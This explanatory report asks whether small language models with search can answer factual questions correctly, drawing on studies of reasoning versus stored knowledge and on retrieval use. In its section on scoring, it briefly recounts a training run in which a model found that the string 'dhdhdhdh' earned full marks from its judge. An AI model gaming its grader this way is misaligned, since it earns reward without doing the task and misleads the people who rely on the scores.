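# Can a small language model with search and source assessment reach correct answers?

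## What would the small model have to do?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The smallest models in use have under a billion parameters and the largest around a trillion. Training also stores facts in the parameters, so a model can produce "Lima" as the capital of Peru without looking it up. These facts are its parametric knowledge, and the share of questions it gets right without search or documents is its closed-book accuracy. This accuracy depends a good deal on the model's size. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes the parameters as a dense encoding of the training text, so a model with more parameters can store more of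 it. A small model can store the capital of Peru, but probably not the year a provincial railway opened.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches passages from outside the model and adds them to its input. In the simplest version, the software sends the question to a search engine once, and the model answers after receiving a few passages. This is poorly suited to multi-hop questions, where one fact is often needed to find the next.

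A search agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a search request in a fixed format. Because the model only produces text, a surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads them and writes either another request or a final answer. The full record of one run is called a trajectory. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test for search agents, reports that these agents do better on complex questions than a single round of retrieval.

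The loop adds a lot of text, all of which has to fit in the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. In Chen and colleagues' tests, each search returned five results of at most 512 tokens. GPT-5, a large model from OpenAI, made about 22 searches per question with the strongest search engine, or up to about 55,000 tokens of search results before any reasoning. A small model that searched as often would have to fit as much text in its context window.

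Sources define "small" differently. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of a phone app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters, and Apple's on-device model has about that many, according to the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025). Other sources define it by hardware. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes any model that runs on consumer machines or phones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, also requires the model to respond fast enough for one user. Most models under 10 billion parameters met this definition in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) advertises a model small enough for a laptop and ranks it against models of up to 100 billion parameters. Here, a small model has about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and one with 7 or 8 billion is mid-sized. The distinction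 matters because a result for a "small" model of 8 billion parameters may not hold at 2 billion.

### The cognitive core

The proposal is to stop using the model as a store of facts. Its two best-known versions date from June 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described one on 2 June at a conference held by the data company Snowflake. His ideal was "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. It would not matter whether the model itself held the relevant knowledge. "Using these models as databases is sort of ridiculous," Altman said, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). He added that OpenAI was not about to release such a model.

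The name "cognitive core" came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders. His post of 27 June, which Blockchain.News summarized in *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, described a race to build a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time, by default, on every personal computer. A forum post, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, had proposed a "pure-reasoner" with tools a few weeks earlier, and Goedecke traces the idea back at least another year.

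Karpathy explained the reasoning that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that most internet text is junk and that models have to be very big to compress it all. Most of that compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". A model with less memory would have to look things up and would keep only the procedures for thinking. Karpathy guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, and that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size. When asked for a fact it lacks, he said, such a model "knows that it doesn't know" and looks it up.

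Altman's ideal model needs no knowledge of its own, but Karpathy wants the core to keep a basic curriculum because, he argues, a model that looks up everything cannot reason internally. He expects the core to come from distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a much larger model. Goedecke doubts that anyone can remove the facts without damaging the reasoning.

The attractions are mostly practical. The Nvidia paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the resources needed for one of 70 to 175 billion, counting time, energy and computation. A large model does not fit in a phone's memory, and Goedecke roughly estimates that running one on a phone would take about 30 seconds per token. With a model on the user's own device, the user's files also stay there. An editor can correct a web page or a database in a minute, whereas a fact in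 the parameters generally stays until someone retrains the model. In the *Evolve* (2026) design, a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters supplies grammar and logic, and an outside store holds the facts.

Some of these gains shrink when the tool is web search. The queries leave the device, so privacy is only partial. An agent also loses part of the saving if it reads 50,000 tokens to find something a large model would have remembered. Still, tools seem worthwhile for models of this class. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared open models under 10 billion parameters on their own, with tools, and in teams of agents, and found that a single agent with tools offered the best balance of performance and cost.

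### One question, step by step

Take an invented question: in what year did the funicular railway in the composer Ilse Marovec's home town open? The correct answer is 1908. The railway company's history page gives 1908, and a travel blog gives 1911. To get this right the model has to go through seven stages:

1. notice that a fact is missing;
2. write a query;
3. choose pages;
4. extract the claim from each page;
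5. weigh the sources;
6. combine what they contain;
7. answer or abstain.

A small model will almost certainly not have the year in question stored, but it can invent one that looks just like a remembered one. The first possible failure is therefore that it answers without searching. *Evolve* sends every factual question through retrieval instead of letting the model choose when to look things up, on the grounds that small models are unreliable judges of what they know. This is a design judgment, not a measurement, but it conflicts with the hope for a core that recognizes its own ignorance. Forcing a search is a reasonable fix at the start of a question. It helps less halfway through, when the model has to notice that a particular step in its reasoning is unsupported.

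Next, the model has to write a search query. This question has two hops, because the model must find the town before it can look for the railway. Searching for the whole question may return only pages about the composer. Real test questions can be much harder. When Chen and colleagues had a larger model split their test questions into simpler searches, it produced about seven per question.

The small model would also have to write each request in the right format, because the surrounding program can't run it otherwise. *Less Is More* lists the ways small models spoil structured output: they add stray formatting marks, translate the field names, break off partway, or produce a valid structure with the wrong values in it. The Nvidia paper treats format as easy to fix, because a little extra training can teach a small model to use one format reliably. That is plausible for the first three faults,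 but much less so for the last, because the format there is already correct.

Then the model has to pick pages from the results. It may open the wrong one, or the right one may not be there. Some of these failures are outside the model's control. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer have it in those tokens. Chen and colleagues also raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% by replacing a keyword search engine with a better one.

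Extraction can go wrong, though it looks like the easy stage. The model should read 1908 off one page and 1911 off the other, but it could pick up the date of a refurbishment instead, or ignore the page and rely on what it learned in training. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to avoid these errors. They call the family "Optimal Cognitive Core", and their aim is close to Karpathy's, though the models only read passages they are given and don't search. Each model writes out an analysis of the question, an analysis of the sources with literal quotations, and its reasoning. It then states whether the question is "answerable" or "unanswerable" and gives the answer.

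One of their examples is a passage in which Charles de Gaulle becomes the first US president in 2022. Asked who the first US president is, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answers de Gaulle, while an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta answers George Washington. De Gaulle is the correct answer if answers are judged by faithfulness to the passage.

A search agent that follows its sources faithfully will report 1908 from one page and 1911 from the other, but faithfulness gives it no reason to prefer either date. Weighing them requires source-quality assessment, which means estimating how likely each source is to be right. A railway company probably knows when its own line opened. That seems obvious to a person, but it depends on background knowledge about what such a company keeps in its records, how travel blogs get written, and how likely it is that 1911 was the year of an extension. A model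 loses this kind of knowledge if its makers remove too much.

Agreement between sources is evidence only when they are independent, so the model would have to corroborate an answer by checking that they are. Suppose a third page also gives 1911, repeating the blog's sentence word for word. Counting pages would then favor the wrong year two to one.

To combine the hops, the model has to take the town from one page and the year from another. If it got the town wrong, it will have an accurate, well-sourced opening year for the wrong railway. Small models find it hard to join facts even when they don't have to search for them. Given ten passages, Savkin and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 60.9% of the questions in HotpotQA, a standard multi-hop test, and 38.2% in MuSiQue, a harder one.

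Finally, the model should probably decline to answer if it finds only the blog, or two equally credible pages that conflict. Savkin and colleagues tested a simpler case, using a version of MuSiQue without the supporting passages, and counted how often each model replied "Not enough information", as instructed. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did so 2.2% of the time, while their own 1.7-billion-parameter model did so 87.2% of the time. The rate for Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 6.3% to 70.0% when it reasoned at length first. A model that declined every question would score 100% on this test, so these scores mean little without the models' scores on answerable questions.

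### What counts as correct

Nearly all the tests compare a short answer with a reference answer, but their methods differ. Exact match gives credit only when the two answers are identical, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This is sometimes unfair, since "in 1908" can fail when the reference is "1908".

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

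F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 can give a right answer and a wrong answer the same score. If the reference is "1908" and the answer is "in 1908", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. If the reference is "8 May 1908" and the answer is "8 May 1911", precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is again 0.67. F1 is also usually higher than exact match, so it is a mistake to compare one system's F1 with another's exact match. In *CAFE* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, the same mid-sized model scores 7.7% by exact match and 10.6% by F1 on *BrowseComp-Plus*.

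Savkin and colleagues use a looser rule for their multi-hop figures, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. For example, "1908 or 1911" would pass if the reference answer were either year.

The other common method is to have a second model judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. This works even when the answer is paraphrased, but the judge can be fooled. Karpathy told Patel about a training run in which a model found that the string "dhdhdhdh" earned full marks from its judge. The risk is greatest when a model trains against the judge, and smaller in a one-off test. All of these methods count a lucky guess as correct, as well as a correct year taken from an unreliable page.

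Five benchmarks come up repeatedly. They exercise different stages, and none of them has conflicting sources as its main subject.

- HotpotQA: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 113,000 questions that each need several Wikipedia articles. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes its two settings: one supplies ten articles, two of them relevant, and the other requires the system to retrieve them.
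- GAIA: Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as finding a clinical trial's enrollment on a government website. Scoring is close to exact match, and people get 92%.
- BrowseComp: 1,266 questions with short answers that are deliberately hard to find on the live web.
- BrowseComp-Plus: 830 of those questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in place of the live web, so that every agent searches the same material. GPT-4.1 is the judge.
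- Humanity's Last Exam: 2,500 expert-written questions, some multiple-choice, across dozens of academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes them as impossible to answer by a quick internet search, so retrieval alone should not be enough.

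## Can reasoning ability be separated from stored knowledge?

The cognitive core proposal assumes that reasoning takes up much less room in a model than facts do. The best evidence for this is VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model does about as well at competition mathematics as one more than 200 times its size, but clearly worse on questions that need scientific knowledge.

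### VibeThinker

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model already trained on a large body of text and code. They first trained it to imitate worked solutions from stronger models, a form of distillation. The stronger models wrote several solutions to each problem in mathematics, programming and science, and the researchers threw out those with wrong answers or failing code. They then narrowed the training to long solutions of hard problems, keeping only problems that an earlier VibeThinker model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

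Reinforcement learning came next, first on mathematics, then on code, then on science. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a checker marked them right or wrong. If p is the share marked right, the problem's weight in training is

w = exp(−γ D(p, 0.5)),

where D measures how far p is from one half and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, the weight is 1 when the model gets half its answers right, and it falls towards 0.5 as p approaches 0 or 1. Training therefore concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. In the last stages the model trained on its own best solutions and on following instructions.

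The table gives some of the results in percent. AIME26 is a 2026 American mathematics contest for strong school students. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench v6 runs the model's programs to see whether they work. GPQA-Diamond has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
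|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards where they could, so the testing conditions may differ. AIME26 is also too easy to show which of the best models is better. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative, and VibeThinker is only two points behind DeepSeek V3.2 on it. VibeThinker also did well on programming contests held in the weeks before its release, whose problems are less likely to have been in its training data. It solved 123 of 128 on the first submission, against 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

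The mathematics scores rise further when the model checks its own work. It writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five key claims in each, and tries to refute them. A solution gets a weight of 1 if all its claims survive, and (4/5)⁵, or about 0.33, if one fails. The final answer is the one with the largest total weight. This method removed 57% of the model's errors on HMMT25, another mathematics contest, and 18% on IMO-AnswerBench, but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond, likely because the model can redo a step of algebra but has nothing to check a half-remembered fact against.

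Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that checkable reasoning consists of a limited set of reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors, which can be compressed into few parameters. Under this hypothesis, open-domain knowledge needs more parameters because a model has to cover each fact, concept and unusual situation separately.

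The results fit the hypothesis but don't test it very directly. Weibo's researchers did not train a larger model in the same way, so VibeThinker's scores reflect its training as well as its size. A cleaner test would vary the model's size while keeping the amount of training computation fixed. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "capacity-hungry" if, under that constraint, it does best with a larger model and less training text than the general optimum, and "data-hungry" if it does best with a smaller model and more text.

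GPQA-Diamond, the only test of knowledge in the report, is also a doubtful one. For example, in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent about $7,800 on further training for the earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 4.3 to 74.4, above the 70.0 scored by DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On GPQA-Diamond, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7, which the researchers put at 20 to 40 points below the leading models. They suggested that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge.

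But 46.7 was 30 points higher than the base model's 16.4, and VibeThinker-3B scored another 23.5 points higher. Training on mathematics and code is unlikely to have added that much scientific knowledge. The base model scored below the 25 expected from random guessing among four options, so some of the first gain may have come from answering in the right form. Much of the rest probably came from better reasoning.

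### Why facts take up parameters

Obscure facts make a better test, because a model can't work them out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 factual questions ranging from very easy to very obscure. Accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model would trail a trillion-parameter model by about 40 points on these questions, whereas VibeThinker-3B trails Kimi K2.5 by only 17 points on GPQA-Diamond.

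Better training has barely changed this. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPQA-Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. This supports both halves of the hypothesis: small models are getting much better at reasoning, but they are not storing noticeably more facts.

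Li's choice of questions exaggerates the effect of size. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. However, the same trend appears on SimpleQA, an independent set of short factual questions. Scores on it rose by only 0.03 points a month at a fixed size, although Li had figures for just ten models.

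This is because a model has to store an arbitrary fact in its parameters. It can't infer that a particular railway opened in 1908 from the other things it has learned. Li estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, since there are around 500 plausible years and 2⁹ is 512.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; a different Li) measured how much knowledge a language model can store. They generated biographies at random, so they could calculate how much information the text contained, and trained models of up to half a billion parameters on it. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. These results held for models of very different shapes. After some extra training, the models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorize sentences.

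A later study by Morris and colleagues (2025) separated memorization from generalization and arrived at a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two studies measured somewhat different things, so 2 to 4 bits is a reasonable range.

Take a model of 3 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, it can hold 6 billion bits. One of the invented biographies gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together contain 47.6 bits, leaving out the name. Dividing 6 billion by 47.6 gives about 126 million biographies. The same sum with Allen-Zhu and Li's other measurements gives much smaller numbers:

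| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies in 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 126 million |
| The same, with parameters then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 44 million |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 63 million |
| 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 3 million |
| The same, with a label on the useful text | 0.5 | 32 million |

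These are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment was a sixth of this size. The compression result matters for phones and laptops, where people often run models in 4-bit form to save memory. The junk result is relevant to Karpathy's complaint about internet text. Cleaner data, or even a label that identifies the good sources, might let a small model store many times more knowledge, though it would still lack many facts that appear only a few times anywhere.

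Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store real-world knowledge vary enormously. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Lu and colleagues, whom Li cites, estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion. Their assumption of 100 passes through the data would explain only a small part of the difference, but the two estimates also cover different collections. It seems safest to treat 2 bits per parameter as what a model can achieve in ideal conditions. Actual models must also learn grammar and reasoning, and their training text repeats some facts very often and others hardly at all.

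### Does reasoning need facts?

Goedecke is doubtful about removing the facts partly because people learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples, and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. The examples may be essential to the method, so removing them from a model could also remove the method.

VibeThinker refutes a strong version of this objection, that a model needs a huge store of facts to reason well about anything, but it does not refute the weaker version. Xu and colleagues did not remove any facts. They took a model with ordinary training and gave it a great many worked examples, which is roughly how Goedecke thinks reasoning has to be learned. A proper test would require training two models of the same size, one of them on text without facts about particular people, places and things, and comparing how well they reason. Neither VibeThinker report includes such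 an experiment.

There is also evidence that reasoning and recall depend on each other. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that can answer either immediately or after reasoning. Reasoning helped them answer simple factual questions, even though most had no steps to work through. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% of one set of questions right without reasoning, and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

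More of the benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, as measured by whether at least one of several attempts was correct. Reasoning that contained an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

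The smallest model in that study had 32 billion parameters, so applying its results to small models is inference. A small model would presumably recall fewer useful facts and invent more. But the facts still helped when they were given as text in the input, which is also how a model receives search results. Retrieval might therefore replace some of the stored facts that reasoning draws on. Without retrieval, the benefit of reasoning is limited. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points, with no gain on the most obscure questions.

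Goedecke also objects that small models may lack broad concepts. In research by Anthropic, a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognizable patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning requires broad concepts, and broad concepts require many parameters, a small model can't be a good general reasoner.

This objection looks too pessimistic for mathematics, since a model with 3 billion parameters can hold the abstractions needed to score 76.4% on olympiad-level problems. The objection is harder to dismiss outside mathematics, because excelling at contest problems evidently doesn't make a model equally good at everything that involves reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scores 28 points lower than VibeThinker on IMO-AnswerBench but 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. Its extra billion parameters may explain a little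 of its lead on GPQA-Diamond, but broader training is a more likely explanation.

One user's experience suggests the same. In a discussion on the *VibeThinker-3B* page, the user reported that WeiboAI's model was far worse than Qwen3.5-4B at writing linear algebra routines from research papers. This is only an anecdote, but the user had compressed Qwen more heavily, which should have put Qwen at a disadvantage. The developers replied that the criticism was fair and that such tasks were not their main target. The task is also closer to a search agent's work than a contest problem is, because the model has to find what matters in a long document and use it.

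Goedecke's remaining objection is about demand. Small models now outperform GPT-3.5, which people once said would be transformative if it ran on a phone, yet they remain "mostly toys" because larger models have improved too. The VibeThinker scores are only partial evidence against this, because GLM-5 is ahead on all four tests in the table, though by just 1.5 points on AIME26. But if a small model is good enough for a task, a larger model's lead may not matter much, particularly to someone who wants to run the small one privately or thousands of times a day.

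### What search can and cannot supply

A search can easily supply an entity fact, which is a fact about a particular person, place or thing. Dates are a good example because even large models are unreliable on them. In Li's test, models gave the right name for prominent institutions and places 73% of the time, but the right year only 47% of the time. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always name it but rarely give the year it opened. Dates are also easy to make up, and models gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals.

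Search is much worse at supplying the concepts and common sense that a model needs to understand a page. Suppose the history page of the funicular railway reads: "Water-ballast working ended in 1910, and electric cars took over the following spring." This helps the model check the travel blog's claim that the railway opened in 1911, though it doesn't give the opening year. If trains were already running on water ballast in 1910, the railway must have opened before 1911, and 1911 is probably the year of electrification. To work this out, a model has to understand that "working" here means running trains, and that a railway can change its power source without opening again.

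Looking up a term works when the reader already understands most of the page. Before looking up "water ballast", the model would have to realize that the phrase was related to the opening date, and the definition would contain other terms it might also need to look up.

Small models probably have much of the everyday knowledge this takes. What a model stores depends heavily on how often it appears in training, and ordinary concepts appear constantly. In Li's test, even very small models got many of the easiest questions right, so accuracy on those questions rose by only 7 points with each tenfold increase in model size, compared with 30 points on moderately obscure questions. The questions were about facts, though, so extending the result to concepts is a guess.

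Missing specialist concepts are a bigger worry than missing facts. GPQA's full title describes its questions as "google-proof", and many of them require an understanding of chemistry or physics that one retrieved passage won't provide. VibeThinker's shortfall on GPQA may therefore matter more to a search agent than missing dates would. Under the compression-coverage hypothesis, concepts as well as facts need a large model. If that is right, a model with knowledge taken out of its core would lose some ability to read technical pages, even with a perfect search engine.

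### A strong reasoner without tools

VibeThinker-3B is not a search agent. According to its model card, reproduced in TerraBytes' *VibeThinker 3B*, the developers did not train it on tool-calling or agent data and do not recommend it for calling functions. Xu and colleagues report no tests with tools. In another discussion on the WeiboAI page, the developers confirmed that they did not officially support tool calling. They thought adding it through further training would take relatively few resources, but had not tried. A user who trained the model on a public set of tool-use examples found that the resulting model tended to overthink.

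VibeThinker could probably learn the format of a search request, since it scores 93.4 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The length of the search results could be a bigger obstacle. VibeThinker's reinforcement learning used a context window of 64,000 tokens, and results on the scale of GPT-5's in *BrowseComp-Plus* would take up most of that before the model had done any reasoning.

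VibeThinker's habits may be harder to change. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that gets stuck should nearly always reason for longer. But when the model lacks a fact, such as the year a railway opened, further reasoning can only produce a guess, and VibeThinker's training gave it no practice in stopping to search.

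## Does a small model search when it should and use what it finds?

A small model with a search tool can answer from memory when it should have searched. It can also search, receive the right page and still give the wrong answer. Two studies disagree about which is the main problem. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) concludes that small models cannot use the passages they receive, so better search would help them little. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that small models use good evidence well enough but don't search for it.

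Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had to read. Pandey's models read raw passages, some probably barely related to the question. In the other study, a 32-billion-parameter model read the documents first and passed on a summary of one to three sentences.

### Passages that contain the answer

Pandey tested the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits. Half of the 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Each model first answered without any passages. If its answer exactly matched the reference answer, Pandey counted the question as "known" to that model, and otherwise as "unknown".

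The models then answered again with 100-word passages from a library covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. In one condition, an ordinary search engine chose the passages. In the other, called oracle retrieval, Pandey put a passage containing the correct answer at the top of the list. The library had such a passage for 756 of the questions, and the table gives the percentage of those questions that each model got right.

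| Model | Known without passages | Unknown, ordinary retrieval | Unknown, oracle | Known, ordinary retrieval | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% of the questions it had not known right when it was given text containing the answer. It also lost 41.6 points on the questions it had known, although the top passage contained the answer it had given before.

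Whether retrieval is worthwhile depends on how many questions of each kind there are. For the largest Qwen2.5 model with ordinary retrieval,

net effect = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points.

The net effect was also negative for the smaller models. Even with oracle retrieval, which always finds the answer, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 4.2 points (0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6).

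The ordinary search engine was limited by its tiny library. Its top five passages contained the answer for only about a quarter of the 1,000 questions, so the 3-point loss is weak evidence of what would happen with a good web search. A pilot test on 200 questions is more worrying. For 70 of them, the passages retrieved for Qwen2.5-3B contained the answer. The model got 26 of those 70 right from memory but only 19 with the passages. The difference is only seven questions, but the passages should have helped. Telling the model to ignore unhelpful passages barely changed its overall score, which was 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% without it, and 19.5% with no passages.

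### Why the scores were so low

The 51.2-point figure for lost answers is probably too high, because Pandey counted a question as known after a single correct answer. A model that has only partly learned a fact may answer correctly with one wording of the prompt and incorrectly with another. Any change to the prompt, even one that added no passages, would therefore have made the model miss some known questions and get some unknown ones right. These effects should roughly cancel in the difference between the overall scores, 18.5% and 15.5%, so the 3-point loss is more trustworthy, although it amounts to only about 22 questions.

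Exact match probably also penalizes retrieval in particular, because a model is more likely to add phrases like "According to the context" when it has a passage to refer to. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, Qwen2.5-3B began with that phrase and gave the dates 1887 to 1889. This counted as wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Accepting such answers raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

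The choice of passages may matter more. Pandey looked for passages that contained the text of the answer, which can appear by coincidence. A passage about a ship launched in 1908 contains the right answer to the question about the funicular railway, but nobody could work out the answer from it. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed the results by at most a point, so the very worst passages aren't the cause, but many of the rest could still be mediocre.

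This matters for the refusals, which made up 24% of the largest Qwen2.5 model's failures. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model replied that the context did not show who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counted this as a failure because the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber. But the refusal was reasonable if the passage mentioned Lloyd Webber only in connection with something else. The most common failure, a reply that has little to do with the passage, is harder to excuse. For example, the same model described the Jutland Peninsula as "a large body of water".

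The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on unknown questions from HotpotQA (16.9%) than on those from Natural Questions (12.5%), even though HotpotQA questions usually need two articles and Pandey guaranteed only one useful passage.

Compression doesn't seem to explain the results either. Pandey ran an uncompressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, and its score fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with the better of two search engines. Pandey didn't run the oracle test on this model. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of the same three Qwen2.5 models on 500 Russian questions, each supplied with reference documents. Three other models rated the answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 scored 0.46 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 with 3 billion and 0.64 with 7 billion.

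Newer models did better. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.58, well above the 0.32 of Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters. A version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.71, close to the 0.73 of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without the documents, GPT-5 mini scored only 0.47. These scores need some caution, because a fifth of the questions came from a yes-or-no set, where guessing is right half the time, and GPT-5 mini was one of the judges. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that small models make no use of the documents they are given. Qwen3-4B was slow, though, taking 71 seconds per answer on a computer without a graphics processor.

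Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, provide the closest comparison. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using exact match and a library of up to 264 million web pages. For each question, the search system picked the eight most relevant excerpts. To measure how well a model used them, Ning and colleagues looked at the questions it had missed without retrieval and calculated

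utilization = share of missed questions it now got right / share of questions whose excerpts contained the answer.

On Natural Questions, this ratio peaked near 42% for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model. The two shares in the ratio may not cover the same questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with Pandey's 14.6%, but the gap is large. The ratio also leaves out questions the model already knew, so it can't show whether retrieval made any of those answers wrong.

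Ning and colleagues also found that better search helped small models. When the library grew from 22 million pages to 264 million, the exact-match score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 23.7% to 31.3%, which is higher than the 28.5% that Qwen3-4B scored with the smaller library. Utilization hardly changed, and the models answered more questions because the excerpts contained the answer more often.

The quality of the passage matters even for a tiny model. Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the paragraphs that human annotators had marked as answering each question in the Natural Questions dataset. With no special training, the model answered 38.6% of the questions exactly right. On MuSiQue, where it had to combine several passages, it got 16.6%. When the model could write out its reasoning before answering, these scores fell to 3.4%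 and 1.3%. Scores for a model this small may therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

| Study | Model | Text supplied | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Qwen2.5-7B | Passage containing the answer's text | Exact match, unknown questions | 14.6% |
| Ning and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Eight relevant web excerpts | Exact match, utilization ratio | Up to about 42% |
| Kotoge and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Paragraph marked by annotators | Exact match, all questions | 38.6% |
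| Baturova and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reference documents in Russian | Model judges | 0.64 out of 1 |
| Baturova and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Reference documents in Russian | Model judges | 0.71 out of 1 |

Pandey's oracle result is probably well below what a current small model can do with relevant passages. But real search results also contain accidental matches, so the result may be a fair warning about a carelessly built search system.

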